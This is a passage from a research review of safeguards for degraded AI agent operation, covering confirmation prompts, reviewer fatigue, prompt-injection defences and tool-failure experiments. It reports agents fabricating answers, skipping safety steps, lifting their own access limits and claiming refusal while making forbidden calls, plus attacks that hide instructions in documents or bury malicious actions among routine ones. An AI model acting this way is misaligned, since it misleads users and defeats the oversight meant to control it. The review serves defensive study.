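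| Who decides | Commands that pass |
|---|---|
| The classifier | 110 |
| A person | 864 |
| A person who has already answered 50 or more prompts | About 950 |
| Both, and either can block | 104 |
| The classifier, but a person decides whatever it flags | 870 |

If the classifier missed 17%, as it did with the 52 real cases, 170 would pass instead of 110, which is still far fewer than with a person.

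In the last arrangement, the classifier lets 110 commands through, and the person then approves 760 of the 890 it flagged. This is slightly worse than having no classifier, because the person no longer sees the 110 unflagged commands. Many confirmation levels work this way, with software raising an alarm and a person deciding.

On these figures, an agent that drops from auto mode to manual approval, as Claude Code does after repeated blocks, lets through almost eight times as many dangerous commands. Manual approval would fail the requirement that a lower level do no more expected harm than the one above it.

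This inference is flawed because the requirement compares the levels in the situation that triggers the switch, when the classifier may no longer be working normally. If the classifier has crashed, the alternatives to human confirmation are running with no check, which lets all 1,000 commands through, or stopping the agent. A person who catches 136 is better than no check, but much worse than stopping if stopping is safe.

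The other problem is that the testers' dangerous command looked like a routine prompt, whereas a fallback prompt can include a warning that something has gone wrong. But even if that warning raised the share of flagged commands that people stop from 15% to 60%, 466 of the 1,000 commands would still pass, four times as many as when the classifier blocks flagged commands without asking anyone.

### Whether a warning restores attention

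Yan's automated-review group is a partial test of whether a general statement at the beginning makes people stricter. These participants knew the assistant would ask them about actions it was unsure of. They saw ten prompts instead of 18, and seven of the ten were overreach. They still approved 46.1% of the overreach, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw all 18. Yan didn't set out to compare these groups, and the prompts looked the same in both, so the difference may be chance. But there is no sign that the statement made people stricter.

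Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested stronger warnings on 303 people. Each participant did three tasks with an agent that an attacker had secretly manipulated, for example by hiding instructions in a résumé so that the agent would recommend the wrong candidate. One group saw a single notice at the start, and another saw a small reminder beside every response. A third group had to acknowledge an alert that interrupted them when the agent's output was suspicious.

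| Warning | Noticed something odd |
|---|---|
| Notice at the start | 8.6% |
| Reminder beside each response | 20.0% |
| Interrupting alert | 25.0% |

The alert roughly tripled the rate at which people noticed a problem, but they still noticed nothing three quarters of the time. Only 2.7% of people with the notice and 17.2% with the alert could say what was wrong. The exact rates are uncertain, partly because the paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes.

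The alert's effect depended on how easily people could check the agent's work. For a web search with citations, the share who noticed a problem rose from 9.8% to 50%. For travel bookings it rose only from 7.9% to 15%, and for email from 9.3% to 15%. A confirmation level is meant to protect actions like payments and messages, which are closer to the travel and email tasks than to the search task. Some people who missed the attack said the alerts had made them trust the system more, because they took the alerts as a sign that it was well protected.

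Human confirmation seems to work better when the person is shown a concrete failure. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily found faults that made an automatic test fail, but when the code passed the available tests, they often missed the fault while feeling very confident. Many did check the code, but with generic checks that couldn't have revealed that particular fault.

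A failed test gives people something specific to investigate, which a general warning does not. A fallback prompt such as "the supplier's account number changed yesterday" is more like a failed test than "please review carefully" is. But an agent often drops to a lower operating level because a condition can no longer be proven, and in that case there may be no specific problem to report.

Warnings have had modest effects in ordinary chatbot use. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes warnings that appeared when a model's answer seemed risky, for example because it might be fabricated. People rated most warnings about possible fabrications helpful and reported checking important claims more often. But most logged conversations continued without an explicit response to the warning, and direct scrutiny didn't increase significantly.

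False alarms would probably make any warning less effective over time. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the classifier flags 89% of the dangerous actions and 0.4% of the rest. Out of 100,000 actions, it flags 89 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones. A person who approved every flagged action without reading it would be right about four times in five, and would learn that most alarms are false.

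The evidence supports the inference fairly well for a silent switch from classifier to person. Safety probably drops less when the switch comes with a specific explanation, but none of these warnings brought people close to the classifier's 89%. The studies also measured different things, since noticing something odd in a survey isn't the same as refusing a command.

Researchers could run a fairly simple direct test by repeating Anthropic's experiment and randomly varying the prompt. Some testers would see an ordinary prompt, some would learn that the automatic check had failed, and some would learn what looked wrong with the command. The researchers would need to include some false alarms among the warnings and count how many harmless commands people refused.

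### Showing people what an action will do

As well as warning people, a confirmation prompt has to show them the information they need to judge the request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a company tells its agent to send an outside auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. A note from a vendor contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the full invoice data into a file called report.csv, then asks for permission to send it to the auditor. Nothing in the request looks wrong, because the recipient and the tool are both permitted.

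The proposed solution, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, records where each file's contents came from. Its prompt repeats the user's original restriction and shows the exact action and its combined consequence, which in this case is that the attachment was built from the full invoice data. The prompt also links to the recorded events so that the reviewer can check this. It doesn't include a judgment on whether the action breaks the restriction.

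In an experiment reported in November 2026, 80 volunteers were divided equally among four versions of the prompt. Each person made 12 decisions, six about harmless requests and six about harmful ones, for a total of 960.

| Prompt | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| With exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
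| With the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Consent ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People approved harmful requests less than half as often with the ledger as with the short description. Their approval of harmless requests fell by only six points, so they hadn't just become more suspicious of everything.

Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the information. The full log and the ledger contain the same facts, so comparing them isolates the effect of how the facts are organized. After adjustment, the approval rate for harmful requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. With 20 people per group, the study is too small to show that the ledger is better than the log. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, each led to seven approvals out of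 30.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new way of displaying what an agent had done. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy didn't meaningfully improve.

Half of the requests in the ledger study were harmful, far more than any real approver would see, and the participants had nothing else to do. The 24.2% figure is therefore probably optimistic for someone who sees one harmful request a month. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues expect habituation to be the main risk when violations are rare.

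The ledger also depends on a monitor, the software that finds the consequences. In a separate test, the monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations and raised false alarms in five of 120 harmless cases. When it blocked actions without asking anyone, successful attacks fell from 52 to six out of 120 for one agent and from 58 to seven for another. Each agent also completed four fewer of the 120 harmless tasks.

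With incomplete records, the monitor found 64% of the violations that built up over several steps, compared with 86% normally. If the invoice agent drops to confirmation because some of its monitoring has failed, the approver will be relying on the ledger when it is least complete.

### Reviewers with too many requests

People may get worse at reviewing requests as they review more of them. Besides the drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment, there is some evidence of this from code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that reviewers approved more agent-written code over time. Among reviewers who had reviewed code from more than one agent, approval rates rose by about nine percentage points for each of three agents. The similar increases suggest that the reviewers changed, rather than one agent's code, but there was too little data to rule out that the code had improved.

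Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what fatigue would do to an approval system. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action for the first C requests, after which their reliability falls by two percentage points per request until it reaches 20%:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of requests so far and r(ℓ) is the chance of catching a dangerous one. With C = 25, sending all 125 test actions to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only the riskiest 64% of actions let 42% through. Sending every action made the system less safe because routine requests used up the reviewer's attention.

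An attacker could exploit this. In the simulation, hiding one malicious action behind 50 routine ones worked 40% of the time when the system sent most routine actions to the reviewer, and never when it sent about a quarter of them.

These results follow from the assumed curve, as Turan acknowledges, and no real reviewer starts out perfect. Anthropic's experiment, published two months later, gives two rough points on a real curve, both much lower than Turan's. If people catch so little even when fresh, limiting the number of prompts prevents some of the decline but can't make an ordinary prompt a strong check.

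Better prompts take longer to read, which makes overload more likely. In the earlier example, a broken email filter sent 50 agents to the confirmation level at once, and they produced 600 requests an hour. Reading an hour's requests at the ledger's median of 33 seconds each would take five and a half hours, so the company would need six approvers working without a break. It would need three with the short description, but they would approve more than twice as many harmful requests.

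The drills with imitation attacks mentioned earlier would work much like Anthropic's swapped prompts, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends something similar. The results would show how many requests an approver can handle before their detection rate drops too far. The confirmation level could then limit requests per approver, and any agent whose request exceeded the limit would have to wait or stop.

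## Experiments on removing tools and refusing delegation

Removing tools depends much less on people's attention than asking for confirmation does, because an agent without a payment tool can't make a harmful payment that an inattentive approver might have allowed. But it leaves some work unfinished, because the tools an attacker would misuse are often the ones the user needs.

Most measurements of this loss of usefulness come from AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack (workplace chat) environments. In its attack runs, an email, file or web page contains hidden instructions. Researchers count how often the agent does what the attacker wanted and how often it completes the user's task.

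### Losing tools after reading untrusted text

The invoice agent drops to the confirmation level after it reads free text from outside the company. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) tested a stricter rule in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Their software labels data as trusted or untrusted and blocks most consequential actions, such as bank transfers, once an agent has untrusted data in its context.

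They also tested FIDES, an agent that tries to keep untrusted text out of the main model's context. The main model can forward an email without reading it, or have a second model, which has no tools, summarize it. The results with GPT-4o were:

| | Unrestricted agent | Same agent with the rule | FIDES with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 152 | 0 | 0 |
| Office tasks completed | 75% | 37% | 59% |
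| Travel tasks completed | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking tasks completed | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack tasks completed | 93% | 20% | 48% |

The completion rates are for runs without an attack. The rule halved the average rate across the four environments, from 84% to 42%, and FIDES recovered only eight of the 42 points lost. With the reasoning model o1, FIDES's rate was 16 points higher than the restricted agent's.

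The rule's effect on performance depended heavily on the kind of task. It hardly affected travel tasks because it still permits many of the tools they need. Many banking tasks, however, require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. The software can't distinguish this from an attack, since in both cases untrusted text leads to a payment.

FIDES resembles CaMeL (2025), which plans from the user's request alone and has a model without tools process untrusted text. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes task performance with CaMeL as comparable to performance without it. But *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss in task performance from systems of this kind at up to 30% on AgentDojo.

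### How much a read-only agent can finish

Kolluri and colleagues also counted the AgentDojo tasks that agents completed without asking a person for anything. Their basic agent needed approval for every consequential action, so the tasks it finished alone are roughly those that a read-only agent could do. With o3-mini, it finished 24.3% of the tasks alone.

When software allowed actions that complied with the data rules, the share rose to 35.5%. It was 50.1% with FIDES and 59.1% with a successor, Prudentia. Prudentia shows the model which actions the rules will block, so the model can plan around them.

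Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a document. If an email contains ten things to do, the user can vouch for the email once instead of approving ten actions. But a user who vouches for a malicious email allows all ten. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people stop every attack they are asked about, but the professional testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped far fewer.

The 24.3% also depends on AgentDojo's mix of tasks. An agent that mostly answers questions would lose much less utility at a read-only level, while one that mostly pays invoices would lose nearly all of it.

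### Restrictions that cost less

Some work is lost because of what happens after an action is blocked. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that shows a blocked agent how it could still proceed, for example by completing a missing step or getting approval for one exact action. The agent can also read a suspicious web page in a temporary branch, which returns only fixed fields such as a ticket number and a severity rating. The main agent keeps its permissions because it never sees the page.

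*SPA* (2026) shows that a restriction can add little security while greatly reducing the work an agent completes. Its agent writes a plan before reading any outside text, and in the configuration that completed the most work, only four of 949 attacks succeeded. Adding rules about data flow stopped those four but reduced the completed work by almost half.

| Restriction | Attack success, without → with | Tasks completed, without → with |
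|---|---|---|
| SPA's data-flow rules, AgentDojo | 0.4% → 0% | 53% → 29% |
| APPA, 20 corporate scenarios | 30–39.5% → 0% | 90–92.5% → 88–90% |
| Prudentia with o3-mini, simulated Reddit | 61% → 0% | 25% → 58% |

When Kravchenko and colleagues removed the suggested ways to proceed from one of their three models, it completed only 35% of the corporate tasks, and still no attacks succeeded. An agent at a degraded level could therefore complete many more tasks if the enforcement point explained each refusal and offered a permitted alternative. But Kravchenko and colleagues wrote both the scenarios and the rules for them, and a company's own rules would probably fit its work less well.

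Restricting an agent doesn't always reduce the number of tasks it completes, at least when someone is attacking it. Prudentia completed more Reddit tasks than the unrestricted agent because planted instructions often confused the unrestricted one. *Environment Steering* (2026) also reports higher average task success on AgentDojo with data-flow rules than without any defense, although the rules blocked some safe actions for one model that was already nearly perfect.

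### Choosing the tools in advance

A company can also limit the tools before the task starts. *Progent* (2025) describes a system whose rules for each task always permit harmless read-only tools. In a comparison on AgentDojo by *Bounded Agents* (2026), no attack succeeded against Progent, which completed about 60% of the banking tasks and 89% of the office tasks while under attack.

Progent can update its rules during a task. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that an update based on text from an attacker might loosen those rules. A degraded level would need to prevent this.

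In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) had a model list the tools, details and order of steps that each request should need. Ordinary software then checked every tool call against that plan. On recorded runs of a 2024 version of GPT-4o, the full check reduced the attack success rate from 45.7% to 3.3%, but it flagged something in 40% of harmless tasks.

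With the required order dropped and lookups of the user's own data exempted, attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time. The defense blocked 8.8% of harmless tasks and still flagged 27.6% of harmless tasks for a closer look. Most of the protection came from the plain list of tools. A simple filter, in which a model removes unneeded tools, allowed 6.5% of attacks to succeed without losing any completed work. A short list of tools is probably the best starting point for a company designing a degraded level.

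### What the benchmarks can show

Shavit's figures are based on the assumptions that a flagged call ends the attack and that the agent doesn't find another route. A live trial with a current agent couldn't test these assumptions, because no attack succeeded even without a defense. Kravchenko and colleagues left AgentDojo out of their tests for the same reason.

Newer models are still vulnerable to hidden instructions, however. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) reports that carefully crafted attacks succeeded 79% to 91% of the time on average, depending on how the agent planned its work. In one setting, attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against some models, including GPT-5. Current models may simply have become good at resisting AgentDojo's well-known attacks.

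Costa and colleagues labeled a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. This gives a clear test of the rules, but a real company can't label its data this way because it doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

Benchmarks are useful for comparing restrictions on the same tasks and for finding which jobs an operating level disables. Their completion rates don't measure what happens to a disabled job. A user may be able to finish it with one click, or the agent may have stopped halfway through a transaction, but both count as one failed task.

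### Enforcement and instruction

A company could leave the tools in place and tell the model not to use them. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) compared this with enforcement by software on six models available in early 2026. They made requests in six regulated fields that the models should have refused, such as requests for confidential patient records. In some runs, software blocked forbidden tool calls and removed personal data from the results.

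Enforcement reduced leaks of personal data in all six models. With neutral instructions, the reduction ranged from 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 31 for GLM-4.7. But the models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, though the experiment could have missed a change of less than about 10 points.

Instructions changed what the models attempted but did not prevent all forbidden attempts. A paragraph telling the models to check that each action was authorized raised the share of GPT-5.2's runs without a forbidden attempt from 31% to 73%. Claude's share rose from 80% to 95%, and the other four models ended between 38% and 64%. In 219 runs with this paragraph, across all six models, the model refused in its written reply but made the forbidden call anyway, so someone who read only the replies would have thought the instruction had worked.

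The forbidden attempts that remained are a reason to enforce degraded levels outside the model. Instructions can't replace this enforcement, but they are still worth adding because fewer attempts mean fewer chances to find a gap in it.

One of Claude's runs shows how a model can come to rely on software to enforce permissions. Claude recognized that the request was manipulative, then decided to "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission" and asked for four production passwords and keys. The software blocked the calls, which would otherwise have succeeded.

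The study used the same rules to block calls and to count forbidden ones, so its count would miss any harmful calls that the rules didn't cover. A company that writes its own rules would have the same problem.

### Reading and sending

Many of the forbidden calls in *Mind the GAP* only read data, so an ordinary read-only level would have permitted them. An agent does harm just by opening the medical records of a patient it has no reason to look up. Shajari likewise doesn't authorize informational actions automatically, because they can disclose data or use up resources.

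In a test of 16 models, *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) found that agents read from apps they had not been given in 76% of runs and wrote to such apps in 24%. Nearly all of the writes sent or created something. Read-only access would have stopped the writes but none of the reads.

A tool that retrieves information can also send it out. Shavit sorted AgentDojo's 69 tools into 44 that look up the user's own data, 24 that change or send something, and one that fetches web pages. Exempting the 44 lookup tools from checks let no additional attacks reach their harmful step, but exempting the web tool let some do so, because a web address can carry private data out. Kravchenko and colleagues describe a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call. Software that considers only what the agent has read before the call would allow it.

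Controlling actions isn't enough to prevent leaks once the model has seen private data. In *SecureClaw*, Ma and Schmid (2026) tested several defenses on AgentLeak, a benchmark for data leaks in multi-agent systems. With Faramesh, which authorizes actions before they run, data leaked in 94% of cases, mostly through messages between agents. The rate was the same with no defense. With SecureClaw, which gives the model a reference number and a short summary instead of the raw document, data leaked in 3.2% of cases. On AgentDojo, SecureClaw lowered attack success from 31.5% to 0.6%, but it also lowered completion of ordinary tasks from 70% to 61%.

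A stricter level, which could be called "read without sending", would permit a tool call c only if:

1. c changes nothing.
2. c reads only from sources on a list for the current task.
3. recipients(c) ⊆ readers(D ∪ N)

Here D is the data the agent has already read, and N is the data that c would add. readers(…) gives everyone who may see all of that data, and recipients(c) is everyone who would receive anything through the call, including the owner of a website or another agent. The third condition combines Kolluri and colleagues' rule for sending data with Kravchenko and colleagues' practice of checking a call before it reads anything. Kolluri and colleagues also let the agent send data if it decided to do so before reading anything untrusted. That exception should not apply at a degraded level if the company is no longer sure what the agent has read.

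Suppose the invoice agent needs to look up a supplier's public address. At the start of its task, it has read nothing confidential and may search the web. Once it opens the ledger, only the finance staff may see its full context, so the software blocks further web searches and the outside document scanner. The agent therefore has to scan its invoices before opening the ledger. The set of permitted readers can only shrink as the agent reads more, so during a long task it may gradually lose every tool that contacts the outside world. The company would need to apply the same rule to the agent's final answer.

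### Teams compared with single agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

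With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. On a second task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, 3 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

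Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer kept to its own part, and often none checked the whole program. Teams tested the finished sepsis program less often, noticed harm less often and were less likely to fix the harm they noticed. Adjusting for these three behaviors reduced the single agent's average lead from 24 points to 4. The explanation fits the news task less well.

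Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The most effective change was to name one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and have the manager write a safety specification. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to the single agent's level.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents with a single coordinator that served every user. Each agent in a team served a different user and competed for resources such as a computing budget or a clinic's appointments. With Claude Opus 5, teams sharing a computing budget achieved 30% of the best possible result, while the coordinator achieved 64%. Larger teams often had agents that did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

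### Whether to fall back to a single agent

These results are limited evidence that an agent should stop delegating when a safety condition fails, because both studies compared arrangements that stayed the same from start to finish. In a fallback, one agent would have to take over half-finished work from several others, possibly without knowing what they had done. Neither study tests refusing delegation as a fallback, and no other published study appears to do so.

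How the company refuses delegation would also matter. It could give the whole job to one agent, or leave the agents running and block their messages. On the shared budget, blocking messages reduced the Opus 5 teams' result from 30% to 7%. In the clinic, the Opus 5 teams did better without messages, successfully booking 81% of urgent patients instead of 70%, probably because they could still share patient notes and a calendar.

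Fixing a team may work better than disbanding it. In the clinic experiment, adding three instructions, such as to book the patient before ending the call, raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%. The coordinator, which did not have those instructions, succeeded 84.3% of the time. In the shared-budget experiment, teams of four and eight also beat the coordinator once they had a lead told to put the most valuable work first.

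Using a single agent also gives up some capability. Paliskara and colleagues point to a mathematical result that OpenAI produced with many agents, and to simulated firms in which teams were more effective than individual agents, though less aligned. They also cite evidence that coordination lowers accuracy on tasks whose steps depend on each other, and that one agent often matches a team of identical ones. The loss is therefore probably greatest for large jobs that split into independent parts. If the invoice agent can't delegate, it instead loses access to records that the supplier's agent has and the company doesn't, so an employee may have to phone the supplier.

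Moving everything to one coordinating agent can even weaken privacy. With every user's request in the same context, the coordinator could mistakenly reveal one user's data to another. Under the read-without-sending rule, it could send almost nothing, because hardly anyone would be allowed to see all of that data.

Limiting delegation is an alternative to refusing it. *Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studied cases in which several agents each pass on a harmless-looking part of a protected record and another agent puts the parts together. Software that checked each part separately let through 413 of 480 forbidden uses, while software that checked the combined material let through none. Both methods allowed 459 of 480 permitted uses that the task required.

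Zhang and colleagues count a test as passed only if the system blocks the forbidden use of data and completes the permitted one. A filter that judged data only by its type blocked most forbidden uses but never passed a test, because it blocked the permitted uses too. By this measure, an agent that refuses all delegation would fail every test in which the user's task required another agent's help.

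## Experiments on how agents behave when tools fail or are denied

An agent that loses a tool before finishing the user's task may report the problem or find another permitted way to do the job, but it may also make up the missing information or skip a safety check that it can no longer run. Several experiments from 2026 counted how often agents do each of these. Most made tools malfunction without warning, which isn't quite the same as deliberately moving an agent to a degraded level.

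### Made-up answers

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and a small web server. They put a fault in one tool in each of 2,100 runs and compared each final answer with the correct one. An answer counted as fabricated if the agent stated something wrong or unsupported as fact, and as an honest failure if the agent gave no result or reported that it couldn't get the data.

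| Model | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 got the right answer almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but made up an answer more than three times as often. A company therefore can't tell from an agent's success rate how often it will make up an answer when it fails.

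The type of fault explained more of the variation in fabrication than the choice of model did, though neither explained much. When the operating system refused access to a file, agents fabricated an answer in 15% of runs and failed honestly in 78%. When a tool returned only part of the data and no error, they fabricated an answer in 38%. One agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because it received only half the rows and added those up.

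To find out whether the returned data caused this, Kaynar and colleagues kept the tasks and the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool sent back:

| What the tool returned | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data, no error | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A message that the data were unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

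Agents made up fewer answers and gave more correct ones when they received a clear refusal than when they received partial data, probably because the refusal led them to look for another source, which every task had. The fabrication rate was 25% with partial data and zero with a refusal for DeepSeek-V4, but only fell from 37% to 33% for the smallest Llama model.

This matters for any level that restricts what an agent can see. Suppose the invoice agent drops to a level where it may read only one department's invoices. If the ledger silently leaves out the rest, the agent may well report that department's debts as the company's total. Refusing the query would be safer. A notice that rows are missing might also work, but the experiment didn't test that.

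### Checking answers against tool outputs

Agents rarely questioned partial or garbled data. In 554 of the 609 runs where such a fault occurred, the agent repeated the faulty call at most once. Kaynar and colleagues therefore added a monitor to do some of the checking. A second, stronger model watches the run after an error appears and can send the agent corrections. When the agent submits its answer, ordinary code looks for the main figures in the tool outputs and sends the answer back if it finds none. The code also recalculates sums, counts and averages. The agent can revise its answer once, so a mistaken objection won't necessarily make a correct answer wrong.

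With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and fabricated answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. The checks in code seem to be important, because an earlier version that only asked a model whether an answer was fabricated rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones.

The monitor helped least with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38% to 32%. In most of these runs it never intervened because no error had appeared, and a total based on half the rows is consistent with the data the agent received. A company could use this kind of check at an operating level that openly refuses access, but it wouldn't make silent filtering safe.

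### Agents that restore their own access

In some of these tasks, a file's permission settings prevented the agent from reading it, and the test environment stopped the agent from changing those settings. When the researchers allowed the change, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers on the affected tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while the smallest Llama model's rose only from 0% to 4.2%.

The study counts this as successful recovery, which is reasonable because nobody had withdrawn the access for safety reasons. At a degraded level, the same behavior would mean the agent had removed its own restriction, so the enforcement point has to be somewhere the agent can't change it. A company that tests a level only with a weak model may not discover that its enforcement point is in the wrong place.

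### How real tools fail

The faults in such experiments are useful only if real tools fail in similar ways. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) based its faults on problem reports from 1,774 public projects that provide tools through the Model Context Protocol. Of nearly 14,000 usable reported failures, 71% were explicit errors, 19% were wrong or malformed results without an error, and the rest were delays or missing responses. About 91% of the failures lasted until someone fixed them, though people are probably more likely to report lasting faults than brief ones.

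The researchers then ran 25 tasks with two sizes of an open OpenAI model and three agent frameworks. They did 1,350 runs, a third of them with faults. The faults reduced the average task score from 8.1 to 3.2 out of 10, but between 88% and 97% of the runs with faults still ended normally, depending on the model and framework. Faults therefore usually led to a worse answer rather than a crash. The score measures how much of the work got done, so it can't show whether the agent was honest about what it had left out.

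In 27 of the 450 runs with faults, an agent gave a plausible answer with little or no evidence from its tools. For example, one agent did a set of unit conversions from memory and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. The same thing happened in 21 and 16 runs in the two groups of 450 without faults, so faults weren't the main cause. Converting miles to kilometers from memory does little harm, but an agent that fills in a supplier's bank details from memory could send money to the wrong account.

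The larger model kept no greater share of its normal score than the smaller one, although the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a modest difference. The choice of framework may matter more. After a failure, one framework usually tried a different tool, while the other two more often stopped calling tools and wrote an answer. This may affect the quality of the result, but the evidence is only suggestive, partly because the frameworks made different numbers of calls and therefore encountered different numbers of faults.

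### Safety steps that disappear

An agent can also get the right result in an unsafe way. *The Detour Is the Danger*, which introduced the ARGUS enforcement system described earlier, covers tasks where a protective step must come before a sensitive one. The agent had to back up a file before changing it, scan a document and check authorization before uploading it, or validate access before querying a database. The first experiment used seven models and 12 tasks, and included runs with no faults, random faults, and faults aimed at the protective step.

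| | No faults | Random faults | Targeted faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended normally | 251 | 247 | 249 |
| Sensitive action without its protection | 33.5% | 37.2% | 49.4% |
| Protection dropped after a fault | – | 9 (3.6%) | 41 (16.5%) |

Of the 50 runs in which the agent dropped a protection after a fault, 39 still finished the task, so they would have looked successful to someone who checked only the result. Part of the gap between random and targeted faults exists because the two kinds reached different numbers of runs.

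The first column shows that many agents skipped the protection even when everything worked. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a protection after a fault, but only because it had skipped the protection from the start in 25 of its 36 runs with targeted faults. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 of its runs with such faults. A company should find out whether its agent uses a working safety check before testing how it copes with a broken one.

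Better information about the failure didn't reliably stop agents from proceeding without protection. In a second experiment with four models, agents dropped the protection in 43 of 143 runs when the protective tool reported its status as failed, 44 of 143 when it reported incomplete, and 48 of 142 when it reported unknown. In 68 runs, agents continued with an unprotected action after a verification tool had correctly reported that the protection was missing.

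### Enforcing the requirement instead of the route

A separate experiment with 864 runs, half of them with faults, tested ARGUS, which applies its rules whatever route the agent takes. Agents without enforcement lost a required protection 97 times, while agents with enforcement never lost one in 576 scheduled runs. A gate that covers every route to a sensitive action should prevent all such losses, so the experiment mainly confirms that this gate covered every route in the test. The result might not hold at a real company, which could have a tool that nobody connected to the gate.

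The experiment also compared a generic message that an action was blocked with one that listed the missing requirements and suggested permitted ways to meet them. The agents had the same tools in both cases. When the protective service failed, GPT-4o mini finished 9 of 35 tasks with the generic message and 21 of 33 with the guidance. DeepSeek Flash finished 28 of 36 with the generic message and all 35 with the guidance. DeepSeek V4 Pro hardly needed the guidance, and Qwen Plus gained less from it.

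The gate must also use current permissions. In 112 scripted tests, authorization expired, changed or became impossible to check between planning and action. A version of ARGUS that relied on the earlier authorization rejected none of these actions for that reason, while a version that checked again rejected all of them. The authority epoch in ACCA addresses the same problem.

### Recognizing when to stop

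Sometimes no permitted route is left, and the agent should stop and tell its user. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 263 pairs of tasks. The agent can complete the first task in each pair, but the second contains a single change that makes completing it wrong. To pass the second task, the agent must refuse or ask a question without having already taken the wrong action. An agent that always refuses or always acts would fail every pair.

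On average, the 17 models passed 81% of the tasks they should complete and 59% of the tasks they should not complete. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs.

Two of the eight kinds of task resemble degraded levels. In one, a tool that the task requires is missing from the agent's list. In the other, the tool is listed but fails whenever the agent calls it. A company can enforce a restriction either by removing a tool or by rejecting calls to it. The table gives the share of tasks on which a model correctly stopped, counting only pairs in which it completed the other task.

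| Model | Tool missing from the list | Tool fails when called |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 93% |
| GPT-5.1 | 46% | 96% |
| Average of all 17 models | 78% | 76% |

The two methods are almost equal on average, but individual models differ greatly. GPT-5.1 stopped much more reliably when a tool failed than when it was missing, while DeepSeek V3.2 did the reverse. These percentages come from about 30 pairs or fewer per model, with one run each and different tasks in the two columns, so only the larger differences are informative. Still, they are a good reason to test a particular model before choosing how to restrict it.

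In 19.7% of the runs in which an agent should have stopped, it carried on as if nothing were wrong. In another 17.8%, it took no harmful action but didn't explain that it had stopped, so a user might assume the work was done. In 2.6%, it took the harmful action and then told the user it had refused or needed clarification.

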